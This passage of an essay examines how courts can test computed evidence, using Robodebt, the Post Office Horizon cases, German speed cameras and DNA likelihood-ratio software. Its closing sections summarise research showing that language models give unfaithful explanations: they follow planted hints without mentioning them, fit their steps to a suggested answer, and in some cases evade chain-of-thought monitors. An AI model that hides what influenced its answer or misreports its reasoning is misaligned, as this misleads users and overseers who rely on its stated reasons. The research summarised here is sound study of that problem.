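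The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission of 2023 on legal warnings given before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that the statute required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A briefing that the minister signed in February 2015 still said the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards left out averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. Once the scheme was running, tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the department kept using it.

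An outside review didn't help either, because in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, though it considered the admissible evidence too weak for criminal charges. A judge who received a Robodebt figure in 2018 could have been shown an official clearance for it, but the statute and a year of payslips showing uneven income would have been more useful.

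### Why readable steps were not enough

The people who ran these calculations could see how they worked. Washington's records staff knew the release formula well enough to apply it by hand, and the Australian officers had a manual with instructions to spread the earnings evenly. Readable steps made it possible to find the mistakes, but someone still had to compare the steps with the law, and someone with authority had to act on the result.

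The mistakes were also easy to miss because each program gave the right answer in the simplest cases.

| Calculator | The fault does not show | The fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Form E | A spouse with no debts | A spouse who owes £45,000 |
| Washington release dates | A prisoner who spent no time in jail before prison | A prisoner who spent 138 days in jail |
| Robodebt | A worker who earns $500 every fortnight | A worker who earns $1,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in 13 |

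The useful test cases are at the boundaries of the rule, where a cap starts to apply, a period ends, an exception takes over or an amount falls to zero. A tester in a hurry will tend to pick the cases in the middle column because they are easy to work out, but even a thousand of them would reveal no error.

*Chaplin* is a good source of such cases. Matthew Chaplin worked casually at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance. His employer paid him for weeks that ran from Monday to Sunday, but his benefit fortnight ended on a Wednesday. The payslips gave only weekly totals, so the department often couldn't tell which fortnight he had earned the money in. In June 2026 the High Court of Australia held that such income counts in the fortnight he received it.

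This suggests two tests. Suppose his payslip shows $300 for a week that straddles two fortnights. If a timesheet shows that he earned $120 by Wednesday and $180 afterwards, the program should put $120 in the first fortnight and $180 in the second. Without the timesheet, it should put the whole $300 in the fortnight when the employer paid him. A third test could check that the program uses gross pay, since Chaplin had mistakenly reported his net pay. A fourth could use a date after 7 December 2020, when Parliament changed the rule.

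Before the ruling, however, nobody could have been sure of the expected answer to the second test, which the parties disputed all the way to the country's highest court. Where the law is unsettled, a tester should record both possible results and identify the legal question that separates them. The program will produce only one of these results, and a judge who doesn't know that the other is possible will adopt the programmer's reading of the statute by accident.

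### Testing a program against the law

A court rarely controls the program, but it can ask the party relying on the figure to do these checks and produce the results. A party who can't run the program can still do the first two steps for her own case.

1. Write down the rule from the statute in force on the relevant date, including every cap, threshold, period and exception. The program's manual is a poor substitute, because it may contain the same mistake as the program.
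2. Work out by hand what the answer should be just below, exactly at and just above each threshold. Add a case with a zero, one with uneven amounts and one for each interruption or exception. Do this before running the program, so that its answer can't influence the expected one.
3. Run the cases and compare the intermediate values as well as the totals. In Washington, total credit divided by the base sentence should never have exceeded one third, and a single line showing 36.4 percent would have revealed the fault.
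4. Have a lawyer read each rule as coded, next to the provision it is meant to apply. This is easier with programs written from the statute, such as those in Catala. Otherwise the programmer can put each step into a plain sentence, such as "divide the year's earnings by the number of fortnights", which any lawyer could compare with the words of the Australian provision. The lawyer should also see the worked cases. In 2007 a Washington state lawyer questioned how the department was applying jail credit, but she didn't work through the numbers and missed the effect on release dates.
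5. Give a named person the job of resolving every failed test and legal objection, and keep the cases to rerun on each new version. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the benefits agency have a system for bringing legally significant tribunal cases to senior officials. Until someone has fixed a confirmed fault, staff should calculate the affected figures by hand from the statute. In Washington that took five to ten minutes for a simple sentence and several hours for a complicated one.

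## When the steps are secret or were not kept

Unlike the officials in Washington and Australia, someone disputing a computed figure often can't see the steps, because a company keeps them secret or the machine never stored them. Courts disagree about whether they may rely on such a figure. In England the argument starts with who must prove that the computer was working.

### Horizon and the English presumption

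Until 2000, anyone offering computer evidence in a criminal trial had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. As Baroness Chakrabarti summarized the rule in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the party had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output. The rule could be burdensome. In 1997 the House of Lords had to rule on a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong, and it allowed the reading because the clock did not affect the alcohol measurement.

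The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal that same year. Since 2000, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* traces the change to two mistaken beliefs: that operators can usually see computer errors, and that most errors come from what the operator typed.

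Horizon, the accounting software that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, shows what is wrong with both. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, regularly counted their cash, and Horizon compared the count with its own record of transactions:

shortfall = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out − cash counted

In October 2015, the Dalmellington branch in Scotland received a pouch containing £8,000. The screen froze, the subpostmaster pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its total was therefore £32,000, and it reported a shortfall of £24,000 although no money was missing. A printout with one line per delivery would have shown the same pouch four times.

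Subpostmasters could see only the last few weeks of transactions on the branch terminal, and they lost that access if the Post Office suspended them. Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, held the full audit data and a Known Error Log of faults its engineers had found. Its staff could also change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Seema Misra, who went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of £74,609, had repeatedly asked for records that would let her test the system. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew of faults that a subpostmaster could not have noticed and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

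Counts of the convictions range from over 700 to the more than 900 given by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), mostly because some include only the Post Office's own prosecutions. Alan Bates and some 550 others sued the Post Office. On 16 December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists the faults by year. The Post Office's side wrote an internal *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2019) after seeing the draft judgment. It acknowledges that the Post Office lost on virtually every point, except that Fraser called the current version of Horizon "relatively robust". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and an Act of May 2024 quashed most of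 the rest.

The government has been slow to change the presumption. When it asked for views in January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* warned that making prosecutors prove every device correct could slow down trials. It also attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. That is only partly convincing. The presumption allowed the Post Office to win without producing anything, and a defendant without the records could not find out what it was withholding. As a peer argued in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available to anyone outside the system. (He believes that the presumption also applies in civil cases. Mayer Brown says that nobody ever introduced it there.)

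In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed to restore section 69. In March she proposed a milder clause, also recorded in Hansard. It would have removed the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both proposals, the second after the minister promised to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. The bill has since become law.

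The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. The draft is meant to improve compliance with two existing sections on hearsay. Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 applies when a computer's output depends on information that a person supplied, and requires proof that this information was accurate. Enforcing it would not catch faults like the one in Dalmellington, where the information was accurate, since one pouch of £8,000 had arrived, but the software multiplied it.

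The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee signed a set of amendments on 12 June, but its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) do not mention computer evidence. At that meeting, members agreed that their rules cannot decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs admissibility. The presumption is also common law, so the rules can probably make it easier to challenge computer evidence but not abolish the presumption.

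### German speed cameras that keep no raw data

Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that other countries are stricter. He cited a letter from the minister saying that German systems must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output. German authorities do test speed cameras thoroughly, but the courts have treated those tests as a reason to ask for little else.

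The Federal Court of Justice developed the doctrine of the standardized measurement procedure in two decisions of 1993 and 1997. It covers procedures whose conditions and steps are fixed so firmly that the same circumstances should give the same result. If the device has official approval and a valid calibration, and a trained operator followed the manual, the judge need state only the type of procedure and the tolerance deducted from the reading. For most speed cameras the tolerance is 3 km/h for readings up to 100 km/h and 3 percent above that, so a reading of 60 km/h becomes 57. The court examines the measurement further only if someone points to a concrete sign of error.

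A driver needs data to find such a sign. The TraffiStar S350 sends out laser pulses, follows the car's changing position and computes a speed, but it did not keep most of the individual measurements. A driver in Saarland whom it measured at 27 km/h over the limit objected to his €100 fine because no expert could check the calculation afterwards. On 5 July 2019 (Lv 7/17) the Saarland Constitutional Court agreed. It held that a fair trial includes the chance to look for errors in a measurement, even a standardized one, and that storing the data would have taken little effort. The courts therefore could not use the reading, although the judges did not find that the speed was wrong.

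The decision binds only the courts of a small state, and courts elsewhere in Germany mostly refused to follow it. The Federal Constitutional Court has taken a middle position. On 12 November 2020 (2 BvR 1616/18) it accepted the doctrine, but held that the authorities must give a driver who asks in time the relevant information they hold outside the case file, including raw data. He does not need to show any doubt about the reading first, because he needs the information to find out whether there is any. On 20 June 2023 (2 BvR 1167/20) the court declined to hear a complaint about a device that had stored no raw data. The driver had not shown why a right to see existing information should oblige the state to create and keep it. The court did not rule that no such duty exists, but in practice a driver outside Saarland has little to rely on.

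This gives police a strange incentive to buy cameras that store nothing. If a camera stores everything, they must hand over the data, and a defence expert may find a mistake in it. The Saarland rule at least makes the side that chose the camera bear the consequences of the missing record.

Approval tests can also miss faults. The Leivtec XV3 had official approval, but in 2020 independent experts ran their own trials and found deviations larger than the law allows. In March 2021 the manufacturer told users to stop measuring with it, and the federal institute that had approved the device later confirmed that such errors could happen in certain situations. Several appeal courts then stopped treating it as standardized.

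### DNA software and its source code

A speed can at least be compared with a second instrument at the same spot. DNA software produces a number that nobody can measure any other way. It is a likelihood ratio (LR), which compares how probable the laboratory's measurements are under two hypotheses:

LR = P(measurements if the suspect contributed) / P(measurements if an unknown person contributed instead)

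When several people have touched an object, their DNA overlaps, and the software works out which combinations of genotypes could have produced the mixture. Suppose that at one location on the DNA, the software gives a 60 percent probability that the contributor has the suspect's genotype, which 2 percent of the population share. The ratio at that location is 0.60/0.02, or 30. Multiplying the ratios from seven independent locations with the same result gives 30 to the seventh power, about 21.9 billion. If the probability should have been 30 percent at each location, the correct result is about 171 million. A juror would find either number overwhelming and could not tell from the larger one that it was 128 times too high.

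John Wakefield was accused in New York of strangling a man with the cord of a guitar amplifier. A program called TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 5.88 billion for DNA on the cord. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treats the source code as a trade secret, and the defence never saw it. In 2022 New York's highest court upheld the conviction in *People v. Wakefield*. It found that validation studies, some of them peer-reviewed, had made the program generally accepted even without disclosure of the code. It also rejected the argument that the code was itself a witness whom Wakefield had a right to confront. Wakefield had been able to cross-examine the developer, Mark Perlin.

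A year earlier, a New Jersey appeal court had reached a different result about the same program. In *State v. Pickett*, a murder case, the defence wanted the code before the hearing on whether TrueAllele was reliable enough to use. Cybergenetics had offered an inspection under strict conditions, which at one point included automatic liability of $1 million if the material leaked. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years. The court granted the defence access under a protective order. It told judges to consider whether the defence has a rational basis for its request that is supported by expert evidence, how specific the request is, and how to protect the company's secrets.

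The *Pickett* judges pointed to mistakes in similar programs. In 2015 the makers of STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, acknowledged coding errors that had affected the ratios in 60 Queensland cases, apparently by small amounts in most of them. New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) had a more troubling fault, an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data from the calculation. The city's laboratory used FST in over 1,300 criminal cases and for years refused to let defence experts see the code. One of those experts, Nathaniel Adams, found the function after a federal judge ordered access in 2016.

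In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) measured what that function did by running the laboratory's own validation samples with and without it. The function discarded data in 104 of 439 samples, and it shifted the results for people whose DNA was not in the sample towards wrongly including them. The laboratory had added the function after its original validation, so the published error rates were for a version of the program it no longer used.

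### The Houston teachers' scores

In the Houston case mentioned earlier, the school district bought "value-added" scores from the software company SAS and used them in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district did not check them itself. The teachers' expert got limited access to the software but still could not reproduce the scores.

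Mistakes were also hard to correct because each teacher's score depended partly on the scores of the others. Correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district told teachers that this would be costly and might change everyone else's results, so a teacher who proved an error could still be left with the wrong score.

On 4 May 2017 a federal magistrate judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. He wrote that when a public agency makes such important decisions with secret algorithms, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. He did not order SAS to publish anything. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to use scores of this kind to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

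This approach deals neatly with trade secrecy, and it could also be used for vendors of risk scores such as COMPAS. A company may keep its secret, but it has no right to have a government rely on the result.

### Whether testing can replace the steps

Those who would accept *Wakefield* argue that a court wants to know how often a program is wrong, and that only tests can measure this. Reading the code does not give an error rate, since well-written code can implement a bad statistical model and untidy code may still be accurate. For DNA, a laboratory can prepare thousands of mixtures from known people and count the mistakes. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology took this approach in 2016. It found the evidence sufficient for some mixtures of up to three people, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA, and asked for more tests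 beyond that. Two years later the makers of STRmix and 31 laboratories responded with results from 2,825 mixtures.

Defenders of secret code also argue that courts accept laboratory instruments every day without seeing their code, and that companies may not invest in software if they have to reveal its code. The draft note to Rule 707 gives this position some support, because it lets validation make up for a process that nobody can explain.

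People who want disclosure reply that a test covers only the conditions somebody thought of, which is how the Leivtec got its approval. The version tested may also differ from the version used, as happened with the FST. They also object that an average is little help in judging one person's figure. Thompson (2023) describes a criminal case in which two validated programs analysed the same DNA data. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the suspect *not* having contributed. TrueAllele gave ratios of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of his having contributed, depending on the comparison population. Low error rates for both programs would not help a judge choose between these results.

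Very large ratios are harder still to test. If a program's ratios are accurate, at most one in a thousand people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more, and at most one in a million should get a ratio of a million or more. Testers can check this for moderate ratios by comparing a sample with many people known not to have contributed. To check a ratio of 5.88 billion directly, they would need billions of comparisons. They can use simulated profiles to make that many, but only if the simulation is realistic.

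An error rate can also be low overall but high among the people who end up in court. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and a software fault creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 accounts. That is 12 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 24, a third of the people accused are innocent, even though the software is right 99.99 percent of the time. In *Bates*, the Post Office's expert argued from statistics that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses, and Fraser rejected the argument.

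Defenders of testing can fairly answer some of this. If a test ignored the relevant conditions or the people most likely to be accused, the remedy is a better test, and the source code wouldn't have shown what share of Horizon's shortfalls were false either. Critics can reply that testers need to know where to look. The FST's effect was present in the laboratory's own samples, but nobody outside knew there was a function to switch off. An expert doesn't need eight and a half years to find such a function, because she can go straight to the part of the code that decides which data to use.

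Source code probably gets too much attention in this argument. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026), Christina Cambo, who defends insurance claims in Florida, asks for the underlying data, the validation studies, and the versions and updates of any AI system, as well as the code. For many calculated figures, a court can start with the records that are cheapest to produce and least secret.

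| Record | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data behind this figure | Wrong, missing or repeated entries | One pouch recorded four times in Dalmellington |
| Known faults and version history | Whether a fault existed on the relevant date | Fujitsu's Known Error Log |
| A working copy of the device or program | Errors under conditions that the maker did not test | Independent trials of the Leivtec XV3 |
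| Source code | Steps that no outsider would think to test | The FST function that dropped data |

How detailed a record a party needs also depends on why the party wants it. In *Pickett*, access to the code was worth the effort because a murder conviction might depend on the likelihood ratio. The timesheets and the pay rule are enough in a dispute over €1,980 of overtime.

### Access under conditions

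If a court decides that the other side needs a secret record, it can order disclosure without making the record public. A protective order can limit who sees the code, where they read it and what they may copy, and the court can punish a leak. Wexler (2018), in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, argues that such orders protect companies well enough for criminal courts to refuse them any special privilege for trade secrets. But an expert who must take notes by hand in the vendor's office, cannot run the program and risks $1 million has little real access. She should at least be able to search the code, run it on the data in the case and change the inputs.

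The judge can instead inspect the material alone, *in camera*. This works for deciding whether a document contains a trade secret or whether a log records the branch in question. It is a poor way to find a programming error, because few judges can read 170,000 lines of code and neither party can point out what the judge has missed. A court-appointed neutral expert can read the code, but the parties still need to see enough of the expert's findings to dispute them.

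Neither method helps much if nobody has independently tested the program before the trial. Vendors could license researchers to run it on their own samples and publish the results, including bad ones. In a 2021 draft review of DNA mixture methods, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded that there was not enough public data for outsiders to assess the methods' reliability. A licence that lets the vendor veto publication would leave much of that problem unsolved. Later defendants could use published tests without paying for their own experts, a benefit that a protective order in a single case can't provide.

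### Proving that a fixed program was run

Cryptography offers a way to check a secret calculation without reading it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that disclosure of source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a decision-maker to account. Their proposal lets an agency prove that it applied the same rules to everyone and did not change them afterwards. For the payroll program of the earlier sections, it would work like this:

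1. Before handling any claims, the vendor feeds the program P and a long random number r into a hash function H, which turns any text into a short string. It publishes the result, C = H(P, r). This is called a commitment. Nobody can work back from C to the program, and the vendor can't later substitute another program that gives the same C.
2. The program receives the worker's hours, rate and payment date, which together make up the input x, and returns y, the €1,980.
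3. The vendor generates a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data showing that it knows a P and an r for which H(P, r) = C and P(x) = y, without revealing either of them.
4. The worker's expert runs a short public program to check the proof. If the vendor used a different program or altered the total, the check fails, except with a negligible probability.

Step 1 is useful even without the other steps. If New York's laboratory had published a commitment when it validated the FST, a court-appointed expert could later have compared it with the program in use and seen within a few minutes that something had changed.

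The proof does not show that the program is correct or that the recorded hours were accurate. The payroll program that rounds every shift down would pass, and so would one that divides by 360 where the contract says 365. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving further properties, such as that a program ignores a certain input, but someone must first state the legal requirement precisely enough for a computer to check it.

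Later work extends the method to machine learning. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) shows how a company can prove that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a stated accuracy on a test, and that the same model produced a particular output. This addresses the version problem but not the problem of untested conditions. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presents a way to generate proofs for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Each proof takes up less than 200 kilobytes and can be produced in under 15 minutes, which is slow for a chatbot but practical for a single figure in a lawsuit. Many commercial models are far larger, though, and their providers would have to cooperate. In *Weber*, such a proof would have established only that Copilot produced the figure of $949,070.97.

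### When nobody kept the record

None of this helps if the intermediate values no longer exist. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which arrived on floppy disks. Lord Beamish said in Hansard that the Post Office had no information on it when he first raised the issue, and campaigners had to piece together how it worked. In March 2026, the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

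In future cases, the missing record may be of a decision that a machine made years before anyone thought of suing. Mark Abramowitz, a lawyer for injured consumers, gave the American rules committee an example. A drug company might let AI sort complaints by telephone, and the system might file chest pain under heartburn, so the company would count too few heart complaints. A human clerk could at least explain how she had sorted the calls. Abramowitz said a duty to give notice before trial would come too late, because the company would have set up the system long before the lawsuit.

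A court's best option is to look for other evidence of the same fact. If the complaints system kept the recordings, people can listen to a sample and count again. A court can also check a shortfall against records outside the software, such as the note that came with a cash delivery. At Dalmellington, such a note would show one pouch of £8,000, and a shortfall of exactly three times that amount would be a good reason to re-examine the shortfall, even without a log.

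If there is no other way to check the figure, the court has to decide who bears the consequences. It can exclude the figure, as in Saarland, or give it little weight. It can also require the party relying on the figure to prove the amount by other means, as Advocate-General Koopman suggested for Dutch tax cases. According to *The use of data from information systems in court proceedings*, Bulgaria's Constitutional Court was similarly strict in an election dispute, refusing to accept fragments from the voting machines' flash memory without their official protocols.

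How a court treats a missing record should depend largely on whether the party could have kept it. Nobody in 1995 could reasonably have foreseen every question about a program on a floppy disk, though anyone who wants a conviction upheld on the program's output must still show that the output was right. A camera maker today can store the laser measurements for almost nothing. An expert who asks a chatbot for a damages figure can just as easily save the conversation. If she doesn't, and the other side can't test her number as a result, the court has little reason to give her the benefit of the doubt.

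## When a language model writes out its own steps

An expert's saved chatbot conversation may include a page or more of the model's written reasoning. A court can treat these steps as a proof, which a reader checks line by line, or as testimony about how the model reached its answer.

A proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. If a chatbot writes that 9 percent of $80,000 is $7,200, a clerk can check the arithmetic. Suppose the chatbot adds that it chose a 365-day year because the contract requires one. The clerk can look up the contract, but she can't tell from the text whether that requirement was why the chatbot chose 365. The chatbot's stated reason is testimony, and it is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer.

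The chatbot's interest calculation in an earlier section failed on both counts. It gave the right total, $18,325.48, but the multiplication it wrote down comes to a different number. A problem is harder to notice when every written step is correct but the model got its answer some other way.

### How one model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, added 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path estimated the sum as "near 92" by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results gave 95.

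The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. These steps are a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, but they are false testimony about how the model did the sum. When the researchers traced the sum in that conversation, they found the same parallel paths at work.

The model learned to add during training, by whatever method made its predictions more accurate. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, written by people who had carried the one. The mismatch between its explanation and its calculation therefore doesn't suggest that it was lying.

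### How the researchers traced the sum

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. Roughly, it has four steps.

1. A single artificial neuron often does several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a more readable replacement for part of the network. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest replacement had 30 million units called features, of which only a few hundred were active at any one token.
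2. They worked out what each feature responds to. For addition they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. One feature, for example, responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.
3. For a single prompt, they drew a graph of which features had strengthened which others on the way to the answer, and removed the parts that contributed little.
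4. The graph describes the replacement, so they tested it on the original model. They suppressed a group of features and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The fourth step provides the best evidence. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. It had kept the size of the sum, but the last digit was now the one that 9 plus 9 would give. (When they suppressed "ends in 9", the answer was 91, although 6 plus 6 would give a 2, and they warn readers not to make too much of such patterns.)

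The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in places where nobody had asked for a sum. In one case, the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal with the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of that volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model gave 1998 instead. So a chatbot may calculate a date in an ordinary sentence without writing any steps, and a lawyer who asks it to summarize a file should check the dates as well as the sums.

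The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even those examples capture only a small part of what the model does. The replacement model may reach the same outputs as the original by different means. The method also does not explain why the model attends to one part of the prompt and not another. The experiments tested whole groups of features at once, and predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later in the network.

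This is still strong evidence that the "carried the 1" explanation was wrong, because suppressing a feature changed the answer in a way that carrying would not explain. But an expert could not use the method to certify a chatbot's damages figure. She would need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give, and would have to trace hundreds of tokens with a method that often fails to trace a single token.

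### Other studies of how models do arithmetic

Other researchers have looked inside models that anyone can download, and none reports finding the method children learn at school. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four such models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the model answers 158 because many of them each raise the probability of that number a little. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for the model to calculate correctly, and the researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to a simple rule of this kind.

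Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a tidier account. In the three models they studied, the internal representation of a number a is approximately a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The sine and cosine terms work like positions on dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. On the dial with 10 marks, the marks are 36 degrees apart, so the number 36 falls on mark 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 falls on mark 9, at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which lands on mark 5. The dial with 100 marks gives 95 in the same way.

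Nikankin and colleagues deny that there is a single algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think they have found one. Ameisen and colleagues see their own results as broadly consistent with both views, since dials of different sizes could produce rough estimates and exact last digits. However, some of the features Ameisen and colleagues found don't fit the trigonometric description.

The disagreement matters less to a court than how often these methods fail. On the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that Llama3.1-8B was right 98.0 percent of the time, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent. These are small models, two of them old, and current chatbots are much better at sums this short. But a person who carries the one can add numbers of any length, while a model that only describes carrying may not be able to. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through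 the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a tiny network that Quirke and Barez had trained to add five-digit numbers. The network failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through four more digits. A tester who accepted a model's correct description of carrying as evidence that it carries would have had no reason to try that sum.

### Experiments with planted hints

Most tests of faithfulness use only the model's inputs and outputs. The researcher adds something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checks whether the chain of thought mentions that influence.

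Turpin and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, followed by a question whose correct answer was in a different one. The models often chose the option in the position used in the examples and wrote detailed reasons for it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent and that the explanations never mentioned the position. Turpin's team also gave the models ambiguous stories about people from different social groups. The written reasons supported stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype, so someone checking a model's reasons for bias could miss it.

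In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent.

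DeepSeek-R1 did better, at 59 percent, in another study by Chua and Evans, while the related model DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length, scored only 7 percent. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that their study used only one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. A score like 59 percent therefore applies to a particular kind of question and hint, and isn't a general rating of a model's honesty.

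Later studies have mostly confirmed the problem. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested more than 9,000 cases and found that models systematically underreport the hints that influence them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on where a hint about the user's preference appears and how it is delivered. Models can also be unfaithful when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

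A lawyer can use that last test. If a chatbot gives persuasive reasons for a 365-day year, she can ask in a new conversation whether a 360-day year is correct. If it gives persuasive reasons for that too, its reasons are very weak evidence of which one the contract requires.

Lindsey and colleagues traced what can happen inside a model when it follows a hint. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. It divided the 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps led to those instead. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model computed the root, and a wrong suggestion did not change the final answer.

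A reader can catch the false step with a pocket calculator. The cosine of 23,423 is about 0.755 in radians and 0.921 in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way.

A model that reached the suggested answer through its choice of method would be harder to catch. Suppose a creditor's lawyer asks for the interest on the $80,000 invoice and adds that her client calculated $18,580. The chatbot could divide by 360 and explain that this is common commercial practice. The arithmetic would be right and the explanation might be true of commerce in general, but the model would have chosen 360 only because it gives the client's figure. A checker would find the problem without knowing this if she asked which clause requires a 360-day year. She would also want to see the prompt, because the client's figure appears only there. The engineer's request to show 3M "0% at fault", mentioned earlier, was a similar hint.

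### When the model cannot manage without the steps

A model usually needs no reasoning to follow a planted hint, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. In a long calculation, though, writing out the steps helps, because a model that writes $7,200 on one line can use that number on the next without working it out again.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, argues against dismissing chains of thought altogether in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It agrees that nobody should accept everything in a chain at face value, but suggests treating the chain more as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning than as the model's account of itself. An observer can learn a lot from a scratchpad even if it leaves things out.

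Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on Gemini models in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Their simple hints gave the answer, while their complex hints took some reasoning to use. A complex hint might give the number of the correct option as one more than the remainder when 3,817 is divided by 4. The models often used simple hints without mentioning them, but they could rarely use complex ones without writing out the work.

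The pattern holds in newer models from other companies. With simple hints, the rate of concealed use was 3 percentage points above the no-hint rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 38 points above it for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the rate fell close to the no-hint rate. GPT-5.5 is much more capable than gpt-oss-120b, so a more capable model does not necessarily disclose more.

This is only partly reassuring for a court. In a long damages calculation, the running totals in the chain probably did feed into the final figure. But the decisions the parties are likely to dispute are often small, such as whether to divide by 360 or 365, or whether to start in 2004 or 2008. A model can make any of these choices without writing down why, and a suggestion in the prompt can easily influence them.

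### The dispute over what the steps are evidence of

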